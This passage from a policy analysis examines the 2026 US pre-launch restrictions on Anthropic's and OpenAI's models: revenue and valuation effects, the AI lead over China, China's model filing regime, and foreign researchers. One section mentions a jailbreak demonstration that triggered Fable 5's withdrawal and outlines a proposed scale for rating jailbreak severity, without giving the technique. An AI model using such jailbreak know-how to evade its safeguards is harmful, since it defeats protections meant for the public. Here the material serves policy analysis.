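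Others predicted that investors would become wary. Kahn wrote that the directive could make them less enthusiastic about Anthropic's planned share sale, because they might doubt the company could stay at the cutting edge if the government kept singling it out. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected investors to question whether any American AI company was a safe investment. Paul Kedrosky and Kevin Bankston had made similar forecasts about the market as a whole. In *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), the consultancy RANE warned of slower American innovation and a victory for Chinese competitors.

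Anthropic's valuation rose despite the launch restrictions. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, before the directive. In the autumn, some bankers were talking about $2 trillion. Some current and potential investors settled on about $1.5 trillion after seeing the company's latest results, according to Shetti and Basil's Reuters report, *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*. Even that was more than 50% above the May valuation.

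The directive may still have cost shareholders something, since nobody knows what the company would have been worth without it. But the forecast flight from American AI had not happened by November. After Anthropic told investors its third-quarter revenue, South Korea's main share index fell as much as 9.3% and Japan's Nikkei 5.4%, according to Inc. Russia. Investors evidently cared a great deal about how fast AI companies were growing, so a restriction that clearly reduced growth would probably have hurt valuations, as Kedrosky reasoned.

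### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic had to disclose its results before selling shares, and the figures make it possible to look for a loss of sales.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result | Fable 5 on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.72 billion | | | Not yet released |
| April to June | $11.56 billion | 144% | $974 million profit | About three days |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | 47% | $567 million loss | The whole quarter |

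The government restricted Anthropic's best models in June, and the company's growth rate fell by two thirds in the following quarter. At first sight, this seems to support the warning. The rate fell partly because a bigger company finds it harder to keep doubling. But revenue also rose by fewer dollars, $5.4 billion in the third quarter against $6.8 billion in the second.

Lost sales during the shutdown cannot explain the slower growth, however. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, so the whole shutdown fell in the second quarter, when revenue more than doubled. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when customers could use Fable 5 every day. Only a lasting effect could explain that, such as customers who left in June and did not return, or who used the model less because the new classifier kept interrupting their work.

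The lost sales were probably modest. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. Daily revenue was probably higher in June, but most of it would have come from models that stayed on sale, and many Fable 5 users could switch to Opus 4.8. The loss was therefore likely a fraction of $2.4 billion. Business Standard's account of the prospectus gives no figure for it. Anthropic's warning of "material revenue losses" in the prospectus concerned Trump's February order that federal agencies stop using its models and the Pentagon's supply-chain designation.

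The slower growth has several more ordinary explanations. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported in *שווי מתחת ל־1.5 טריליון דולר?* that OpenAI was offering businesses a wider range of tools at lower prices, Google and Meta had launched models that matched Anthropic's at some tasks, and customers who wanted to save money were trying open models. Anthropic was also deliberately turning away some business by trying to stop companies from using Claude's answers to train their own models. It estimated that these companies provided 5% to 7% of its revenue.

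Some customers had begun to hesitate before the directive. Inc. Russia reported that in a survey of almost 400 companies in April and May, before the government had restricted anything, one in four had postponed or cancelled an AI project.

Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity secured through short-term commitments, which cost much more than long contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. A company that buys expensive extra capacity usually has more demand than it can serve, so the purchase suggests that Anthropic's customers had not left.

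The restrictions may have contributed slightly to all this. Measuring their effect would require a comparison with a similar company that did not face them, but OpenAI, the obvious candidate, had a restriction of its own.

### Customers and later launches

Nobody has published a count of customers who left Anthropic because of the directive, but the available figures show growth. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, compared with about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before.

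These figures rule out a mass departure of customers, but they would not show a small one. They cover a whole year, so a customer that multiplied its spending in the spring and then moved some of it to a competitor in July would still count as a success.

Some customers may have protected themselves without leaving Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that the government could remove a model "at a moment's notice" and suggested that they might want open models they could own, or to avoid the newest models altogether. A business that followed this advice might keep its contract with Anthropic but build its next product on something else. Anthropic would then lose future sales that could not be identified from any quarterly report.

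An effect on later launches is just as hard to find. Google released its July model after the government had seen it, but without a planned date there is no way to tell whether it was late. Anthropic's next model will come out later than it might have because the company chose to postpone its training for safety reasons, so the government did not cause that delay.

### Waiting, surprise and fear

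The costs that can be identified came from several sources, and a licensing law would not reproduce all of them.

The restrictions affected OpenAI mainly by making it wait. For 13 days, the company could sell a finished product to only about 20 customers, and it earned less than it otherwise would have. Network defenders outside that group also went without the product. Any system of pre-launch permission would cause losses of this kind, and a 30-day review would more than double them.

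Much of Anthropic's trouble came from surprise. Customers had three days to start using Fable 5 before it became unavailable on a Friday evening. Businesses that had already moved their work to it had to move back, then decide in July whether to trust it again. If officials had held the model for 19 days before its launch, customers would have kept using their older models. Officials could also have avoided some of the disruption by raising the problem during the weeks of testing before the launch, or by giving Anthropic a few days to fix it.

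The lack of criteria did a different kind of damage, because Anthropic could not know that a narrow jailbreak, of a kind that works on every model, would be enough to get Fable 5 withdrawn. A developer that doesn't know what will get its model withdrawn will tend to make its safeguards stricter than necessary, and its customers will get more refusals. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless requests, and it blocked more after the directive.

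It has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would rate how much a technique adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon technique would score very low for added ability if Anthropic is right that Haiku 4.5 could do the same. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale by June, the argument might have ended within days. Anthropic would also have found it harder to dismiss a finding that scored high.

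Fear of retaliation is the hardest effect to measure. Warner said that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives. Two weeks later, officials also held up OpenAI's model, which weakens that suspicion because the government was on much better terms with Altman. But a company can fear retaliation merely because it thinks that officials might punish it and that the next directive could arrive as suddenly as the last.

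Anthropic's promises after the shutdown may partly reflect this. The company offered the government early access to its models, staff to work beside official testers, teams devoted to the government's priorities, and significant computing power. Some of this would be useful for safety, and the company had worked with government testers for nearly two years. Still, it made the offer in its announcement that the controls had ended, while preparing to sell shares. Bove pointed out that investors would worry about a company whose models the government could turn off at will.

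A law with published tests and a deadline would remove most of the surprise, but waiting would still hurt developers. It would reduce the fear only if Congress also limited the use of export controls for the same purpose.

### Two cases and a permanent system

A permanent system would have to handle far more models. In June, cabinet secretaries took part in the negotiations, and OpenAI got its answer in 12 days. They could not do this for every release when American developers may release six models in three months. Ordinary officials would have to take over, and they might be slower because they had less authority or faster because they had done it before. Altman expected OpenAI's second review to be easier, while the industry's comparison with the FDA implies the opposite. Two first attempts are too little evidence to show which is right.

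The companies were also unusually well placed to survive a delay. Anthropic had other popular models to sell, and Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* puts its cash and short-term investments at $132 billion at the end of September. A start-up whose only product was the restricted model would have had nothing to sell for 19 days. A loss would also be easier to notice in a company whose revenue was growing by 10% a year than in one growing by around 1,200%.

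Investors may have reacted calmly because they thought June was an exception. They could read the return of Fable 5 and the release of GPT-5.6 as signs that the government would always give way within a few weeks. A law covering every future model would change what they expected to earn for years. It might lower their estimates because each launch would be later, or raise them because there would be less uncertainty. Anthropic's 2026 valuation reflects neither effect.

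The government eventually let both companies go ahead. It never told a developer that a finished model was too dangerous to sell, so there is no evidence of what a lasting refusal would do to a company that had spent billions on training. There is equally little evidence about the benefit of the restrictions. If Anthropic had left Fable 5 running, a hacker might have used it to break into a hospital on 20 June, or nothing might have happened. Officials have not identified an attack that the restrictions prevented, and such an attack would be difficult to identify.

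## Whether launch delays would hand the lead to China

People who warn that the United States could lose its lead to China may mean a technical, commercial or military lead. American companies build the most capable models, and they compete with Chinese companies for users abroad. Both governments also want a military advantage, for example from a model that finds ways into an enemy's computer networks before the enemy has one like it.

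A release delay mainly loses a developer users. It doesn't make the model less capable, and the developer can keep working on the next one. A delay also has little effect on military advantage, because officials can give a model to the armed forces and intelligence agencies before it goes on sale. Trump's order in February that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models probably kept more AI from American forces than a 30-day review would.

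A development delay is harder for outsiders to notice because the finished model is already on sale. But customers and armed forces have to wait longer to use the next one.

Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI thinks people in Washington often confuse these contests. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people there how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and getting no clear answer from anyone. If the only answer is "larger", any delay looks dangerous, even one much shorter than the lead.

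### A 30-day review and a 90-day lead

Suppose an American developer finishes a new model every 91 days, and a Chinese rival matches each one 90 days later. Suppose the US government then introduces a 30-day review before launch.

The review might not delay a launch if officials test the same version of the model during the weeks when developers are already testing it. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-5.6, which it showed to officials for about a month before announcing it, although it then had to wait another 13 days.

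If the review begins only after the developer finishes its own tests, each model comes out 30 days late. These delays do not accumulate, because the developer works on the next model in the meantime. Its product lead over the rival falls from 90 days to 60 and stays there, while its research lead remains 90 days.

The warning comes true if work on the next model stops during every review. The developer then loses 30 days per model, or 120 days over four models, which is more than its 90-day lead. The rival catches up at the end of the third review, about nine months after the first one began.

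A review could also interrupt part of the work, perhaps because the people who know the model best have to answer officials' questions. If a quarter of the work stopped, the developer would lose seven and a half days per model, and its lead in capability would last about three years.

| During the review | Lead in products at the third launch | Lead in capability after the third review |
|---|---|---|
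| The developer is still doing its own tests | 90 days | 90 days |
| Work on the next model continues | 60 days | 90 days |
| A quarter of that work stops | 45 days | About 68 days |
| All of that work stops | None | None |

These figures assume that every review takes exactly 30 days, that officials never ask for changes, that the developer cannot make up lost time, and that late launches do not leave it short of money. They also assume that the rival faces no review and keeps to its old timetable.

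The assumption about the timetable probably overstates the danger. Launch delays would also slow distillation from American models, and a Chinese developer may be unable to speed up while the Americans wait. Qian argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory limits Chinese developers more than any lack of electricity or data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot use the extra power for AI without the chips.

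In an October post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. But Anthropic waited four months rather than one, and did so alone, whereas a rule would also have held back its American competitors.

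### Delays to training and to internal use

Even a delay to development may set a company back by less than the length of the delay. When Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, the AI Futures Project used its model of how AI could speed up AI research to estimate the effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that such a delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so it can presumably start training with better methods than it had in November.

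Shareholders did not seem worried either. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. But index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the news.

A developer would lose much more time if it had to wait 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants, before using a finished model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay an AI as good as the best human AI researchers by about two months, and one that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

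*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model to estimate delays to superintelligence, a later milestone. It estimates that a 14-day wait before each launch would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because each late AI model delays its successors, but shorter than all the waits combined because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates are not independent, since they come from the same forecasting model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain the results are.

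If these estimates are roughly right, what a developer may do during a review matters more than how long the review takes. A rule that applies only to public launches would delay the developer's research little or not at all. A 60-day ban on internal research use could eventually reduce its lead by more than 90 days, if Chinese developers did not slow down too. Most proposals for testing before launch do not restrict internal use, but June's export-control directive did, because it also covered Anthropic's foreign researchers.

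### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates differ on whether 90 days is a realistic lead. Most compare open-weight models with closed ones, because anyone can download an open model and test it. The best open models are Chinese, so this comparison is a fair guide to the gap between the two countries. It is still rough, because Chinese companies keep some models closed and American companies have models they have not released.

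Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures how far an open model trails closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached its score. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which had the same score. By 3 December 2026 the gap had grown to 93 days, only because a month had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, an American open model, was 175 days behind at release.

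The research group Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity than in general ability. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Barry found that in October, China's GLM-5.3 was at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months between January and May.

Most other measurements are in the same range. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared an earlier model in the series with American ones. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model and another Chinese one, DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are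 now just 4 months behind*.

| Source | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | December 2026 | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
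| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |

In June 2026, however, Axios reported that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best American ones in cybersecurity. Uren (2026) took a similar view in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

CAISI's results are hard to reconcile with this. On ExploitBench, models get a browser component with a known flaw and must build the most powerful attack they can. GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for an early version of Mythos. The June evaluators may have set narrower tasks. Anthropic says even its small Haiku 4.5 model could produce the demonstration that led to Fable 5's withdrawal. A Chinese model only as capable as Haiku 4.5 could therefore seem to match Fable 5 on a test like that.

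Public tests can also understate a gap. GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos 93% on GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, but they scored 42% and 80% on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Models may have seen public questions during training, and a test can't distinguish good models once they all score above 90%. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones.

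Developers can also choose test conditions that favor their models. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that all of the model's published scores came from its highest effort setting. He thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six.

It is not clear that the gap is closing. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. But in general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about three months in October 2025 and slightly more the following May. Yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the gap had varied between 2.2 and 9.8 months, depending on which open model had just come out.

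AI also improves more in a month than it used to. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task that AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead of its rival can handle tasks about twice as long, and 30 days of progress increases task length by about 21%. In September, Mozilla had found that open models were improving faster than closed ones, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open models would have caught up if both rates had continued, but METR's later figure is faster than either, so the leaders do not seem to be slowing down.

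The June executive order concerns cybersecurity, where recent estimates of the US lead over China run from four to seven months. A 30-day review that delayed only the launch would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. A model that is months behind can still do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users.

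### China's own checks before launch

Chinese developers also face a government check before launch. Before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public, a company must pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that more than 700 large models had completed this filing by the end of 2025. The rules took effect in August 2023, so the regulator accepted an average of about 25 models a month. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed just over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026.

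The assessment mostly covers what a model writes. TC260-003, a Chinese technical standard from 2024, requires developers to screen their training data for illegal material and test the model with at least 2,000 questions. The questions cover 31 risks, including subversion, terrorism, discrimination, and privacy violations. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions. It must also answer nearly all the questions on another list, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything.

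The regulator's public lists show when a model passed but not when its developer applied, so it is hard to tell how long developers wait. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public at the end of August. Baidu's case may not be typical, because the rules were not yet in force for most of those five and a half months.

Graylin and Rosenwasser rightly conclude that review before launch can coexist with a fast-moving industry. Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of the best American models while going through these checks. But Graylin and Rosenwasser count only the models that passed, so they miss any that failed or came out late. Most of the 700 cannot have been frontier models, since no country has that many frontier developers. Chinese companies might also have been faster without the checks, although Qian's point about chips suggests a more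 important reason they are behind.

The bigger difficulty is that the two countries worry about different things. A regulator can reuse a list of forbidden questions for every model and mark the answers quickly, but skilled people may need to work with a model for weeks to find out whether it can break into a bank's systems. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building attacks on software, and the model never refused. CAISI ran the downloaded model on its own computers, so Z.ai's public service may be stricter. Still, China's checks evidently do not prevent a company from publishing a model that will help build such attacks.

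China's system provides better evidence about the effects of waiting to launch than about the effects of testing. It covers services for the Chinese public, so a developer can use a model internally and train its successor while the filing is under way. The review therefore delays products but not research, and Chinese companies have kept up their research.

Chinese companies sometimes wait by choice as well. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which were better than the domestic chips they could get. This is another sign that Beijing is not racing at any cost, though it may just be planning for a longer race in which it wants its own chip industry.

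### Why customers choose Chinese models

The evidence about users is more worrying for American companies, but most of it has little to do with launch delays. On OpenRouter, Chinese open models handled less than 2% of traffic in late 2024. In 2026 they handled about 61% of the traffic among the top models, Graylin and Rosenwasser report. By March 2026, three months before the US government held up any launch, Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads, according to the newsletter Technically, and developers who adapted an existing model usually started from Qwen.

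The usual reason was price. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen because it was fast, cheap and good enough, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*. Mozilla found an open model that scored two points below Fable 5 on a general index and cost 30% as much. On a test of computer tasks, GLM-5.2 came within about four points of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for less than a fifth of the cost.

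Chinese models' share of usage on OpenRouter overstates their share of spending, because programmers send huge amounts of routine work to cheap models and pay more for difficult jobs. Closed models earned 96% of the revenue on the service between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure in Tom's Hardware. The Chinese share has grown since then, so closed models' share of revenue may have fallen. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), expects open models to gain mainly in repetitive automation and thinks their future depends more on economics than on ability.

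Understanding AI spoke to people whose organisations could not use the cheaper Chinese models because of public image or compliance rules. The largest models are also expensive to run even when they are free to download. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips, so most customers would have to rent it from somebody else.

A launch delay would make the price difference matter more. In the earlier example, without a review, the American developer launched a new model about a day after its Chinese rival matched the old one, so it nearly always had the best product on sale. With a 30-day review, the two would be level for about 31 days in every 91. During that third of the year, the American developer's customers would be paying more for a model no better than the Chinese one. Some would accept this because they were used to the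 product or expected a better one within weeks. But a company choosing a supplier for several years might make its choice while the two models were level and the Chinese one was cheaper.

The delay alone would give customers little reason to switch to Chinese models. A business that switched to avoid a month's wait for the newest American model would get something about as good as the older American model it already had. It would save money, but that option existed before the review did.

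Europeans have often had to wait longer than a month for American AI products. Apple released its AI features on iPhones in the United States in October 2024 but not in the European Union until the following spring, and blamed EU competition law for the delay. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, after Ireland's privacy regulator objected to its use of people's posts for training, and launched it there in March 2025. Neither company was waiting for a licence to release a model. Chinese companies did not automatically gain from the delays, because European law applies to them too. Italy's privacy regulator, for example, blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025.

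An American review could delay American launches everywhere while Chinese models stayed available. Chinese open-weight models would stay available in the United States too, because the August framework exempts them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, that there was "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones.

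Foreign customers may worry more about losing access to a model than about getting it late. Within days of the June directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as a model that anyone could download and run without depending on a foreign government. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open models to "control their fate".

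Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as the market's response to the directive. Z.ai cannot have trained a model in a few days, but it could decide when to release it and how to advertise it. A government ministry that saw Fable 5 become unavailable on a Friday evening has a reason to prefer a model it can run on its own computers, even if that model is several months behind. A published 30-day review would not create the same reason unless officials could also withdraw the model after launch.

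## Whether permission would drive researchers away

In June 2026, foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a Commerce Department directive that also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, including engineers who had worked on the models. A researcher choosing an employer might worry more about losing access like this than about a late launch.

A late launch could also matter. Suppose a researcher has spent a year on the imagined developer's model, and officials hold it from 1 April to 1 May. She has to wait 30 more days to see people use it, but she can start on the next model meanwhile. A refusal would be worse, because a product that nobody has seen does little for her reputation. If she also can't use the model inside the company during the review, she loses her best research tool for a month.

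A researcher's shares could also lose value. Futures contracts on Anthropic's shares fell 3% on news of the June directive, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. Someone with $1 million in shares would have lost $30,000 on paper. But Anthropic's valuation rose over the following months, so anyone who left because of that fall would probably have regretted it.

Requiring permission could also make a job more attractive. Some researchers worry that their employer will release something dangerous because its competitors are about to. They might be happier working under a rule that lets somebody outside the company block a release, provided the rule binds competitors too.

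### Foreign staff at Anthropic

The deemed-export rule applied even to foreign nationals working in the United States. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* that many of Anthropic's foreign employees could not access the two models without a licence. Permanent residents were exempt, but not everyone knew this, and a rumour spread that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, could not use its best model. Karpathy has a green card, so the ban did not apply to him.

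Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains what a longer ban would have involved. An employer must apply for a separate licence for each foreign employee and enclose a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will reach people who should not have it. The employee cannot do the controlled work until officials decide. Nationals of some partner countries can receive certain technologies without a licence, but there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Under the separate rules for weapons technology, the government's policy is to refuse Chinese nationals altogether.

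The controls lasted 18 days, which left little time to find another job, but staff did not know then that they would end so soon. Nearly a week after the order, many still had little idea why the government had issued it, and managers had changed their explanation several times, according to NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*, which relays New York Times reporting. One employee asked, "At what point does this just feel like they don't want us to exist?"

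The worry spread to other companies. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that America's lead depended on hiring the best people from anywhere in the world, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026). The companies had some reason to worry, because officials preparing the June executive order had discussed barring foreign nationals from work on such models, though a source told Gold that the idea never reached a draft. Reed Albergotti wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) that applying the directive's terms to every laboratory might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many foreigners work on them.

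A launch licence need not have any of these effects. Officials can hold back a product without checking the nationality of the people who built it, and the main proposals from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not depend on nationality. Secrecy could cause a milder version of the problem, because the government's test of hacking ability is classified and foreign nationals generally cannot get an American security clearance. A foreign researcher might therefore be unable to learn what officials had found wrong with her own model.

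Just Security recommends vetting staff according to what they can access. For most, this would mean checking only their immigration status and government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or test them for biological and cyber dangers, would also be asked about their foreign contacts, and the few who could copy a model's parameters would face the strictest checks. A national security memorandum that Trump issued a week before the directive had offered companies help with vetting. Such checks would be intrusive, but a foreign researcher might prefer them to being shut out by letter on a Friday evening.

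Foreign researchers may also worry more about their visas than about launch dates. Someone who could lose her right to live in America is unlikely to choose an employer based on whether its model comes out a month sooner. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that its political positions could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". The administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 on some petitions for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. It also wants to end the 60-day period that foreign workers have to find a new job before they must leave the country.

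### Access during the 30-day review

Staff could also lose access to a model under the voluntary framework that the White House finished in August. During the 30-day review, "employees would be limited from accessing models", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Axios did not specify whose employees would be limited or how strictly.

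If the limits apply to government employees, they protect the developer's secrets, and its researchers may not notice them. This reading fits the June order, which directed officials to protect the models that companies lent them. If the limits apply to the developer's own staff, they could be a serious burden. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, and by then researchers may already be relying on the model to write code and run experiments. They would have to go back to the previous model for up to 30 days, which would delay some development as well as the release.

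OpenAI has since put its Astra model through the review. CBS News reported in September that Sam Altman called the process "productive". He would have been less likely to say so if officials had locked his researchers out for a month, although he also had good reason to be polite. The review is voluntary, so a developer that found its limits intolerable could in theory decline it.

### How many researchers come from abroad

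American laboratories do not publish what share of their staff is foreign. Rahman reports that, according to government records, 219 Anthropic workers received H-1B approval between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That is about 4% of the roughly 5,600 employees LinkedIn listed in July. The true foreign share is almost certainly much higher, because this figure leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas.

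Conference papers give a better idea of the whole field. Damien Ma and Yang Binyi of Carnegie China, a research centre, studied 10,280 researchers who had papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. InfoCom reports the study's main results.

| Share of researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
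| Working in China, among those with a first degree from China | 57% | 69% |

Only 13% of the 2025 authors took their first degree in the United States, although 34% worked there. Even if all of that 13% had stayed, more than 60% of the researchers working there would have taken their first degree abroad.

China is the largest source. In 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Ma found that this share had since risen by four percentage points. If the two figures were counted in the same way, the share is now about 42%.

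These figures show where people studied, which is not always where they are citizens, and they cover universities as well as companies. They may miss researchers at secretive laboratories, who publish little. Still, American AI clearly depends on people whom a nationality rule could affect, and this is the strongest part of the industry's warning about recruitment.

The figures also show that the United States' share of researchers fell by 12 points between 2022 and 2025. Washington mostly had light rules or none in that period and had not yet held up a launch, so pre-launch permission did not cause the decline. Ma's study attributes the growing number of Chinese researchers who stay at home to better opportunities there and to obstacles to entering the United States.

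### Researchers who have left for China

Gary Marcus predicted in June that the directive would convince many Chinese-born researchers at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI to go home, Kahn reported. No public count of departures supports this prediction.

Earlier threats did not cause a mass departure of Chinese AI researchers from American institutions. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers with first degrees from Chinese universities who, in 2019, had papers at NeurIPS and worked at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, including 41 at companies, while ten had gone to Chinese institutions and three were elsewhere. In those six years they had lived through visa delays, accusations of espionage, and talk of banning Chinese students altogether.

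Of the ten who left, two had founded companies and two had taken senior AI roles at large technology firms. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, which compete with American ones. A few departures can therefore do a country considerable harm that an average would not show.

Departures may also have increased since that study. Three recruiters told the Financial Times in April 2026 that they had helped about 30 researchers move from the United States to China in the previous 12 months, compared with fewer than ten in the year before, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *구글 17년 연구자·오픈AI 핵심 인재도 중국으로*. This increase came before the June directive. The recruiters see only part of the market, and their placements could have risen because they found more clients.

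Tian Yonglong, who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, joined the Chinese company Tencent in July, which fits Marcus's timing. But nothing published connects his decision with the directive, and senior people often negotiate such moves for months. Yao Shunyu had left OpenAI for Tencent the previous December, before the government had restricted any model. Tencent put Yao in charge of its language models and the computing systems behind them.

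That kind of authority is one of the usual attractions of working in China. Recruiters told the Financial Times that a Chinese salary sometimes buys more than one in Silicon Valley after tax and living costs, and that family and housing also influence people's choices. In *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars*, Zijing Wu writes that Yang had plenty of ways to stay in America. Apple also offered him a job in Beijing, but he wanted to start his own company. Another founder told Wu that his start-up would probably be worth at least ten times as much in the United States, but he still thought he had a better chance of building what he wanted in China.

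Wu also found that some founders liked China's "unified regulatory framework". This counts against the industry's warning, because that framework includes a government check before launch. The need for permission evidently did not keep these founders away. They may even have preferred one demanding set of national rules to many uncertain ones.

China also does not need every researcher to return. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, traced 356 people who had worked on DeepSeek's main models and found that 53.5% had never studied or worked outside China, and that 70% of those with American experience had gone back. But people who work on Chinese models would be expected to live mostly in China, so the 87 people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed are better evidence of what researchers in America usually do.

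Interviews with recruiters, founders and researchers for CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* also suggest that the return to China is selective rather than general. Will Wang, who left Apple for China and later founded a smart-glasses company there, said that he needed China's factories to make hardware but would have needed to be in Silicon Valley to lead in AI.

### Scientists under the China Initiative

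Scientists of Chinese descent have faced a comparable threat before. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage in which it investigated many academics. Several prominent cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in 2022.

Researchers at Stanford counted the scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and then left. ICAS's *Coming Home* gives the results for selected years.

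| Year | Departures | Share going to China |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 900 | 48% |
| 2015 | About 1,400 | About 55% |
| 2021 | About 2,621 | 67% |

The number moving to China therefore roughly quadrupled, from about 430 to 1,760 a year. But much of the increase came before the Initiative. Departures grew by about 9% a year between 2010 and 2015 and by about 11% a year between 2015 and 2021. The second period covers three years before the Initiative and three after it began, as well as the pandemic, so these totals cannot isolate its effect. China was also spending more on science throughout, which would have attracted people anyway.

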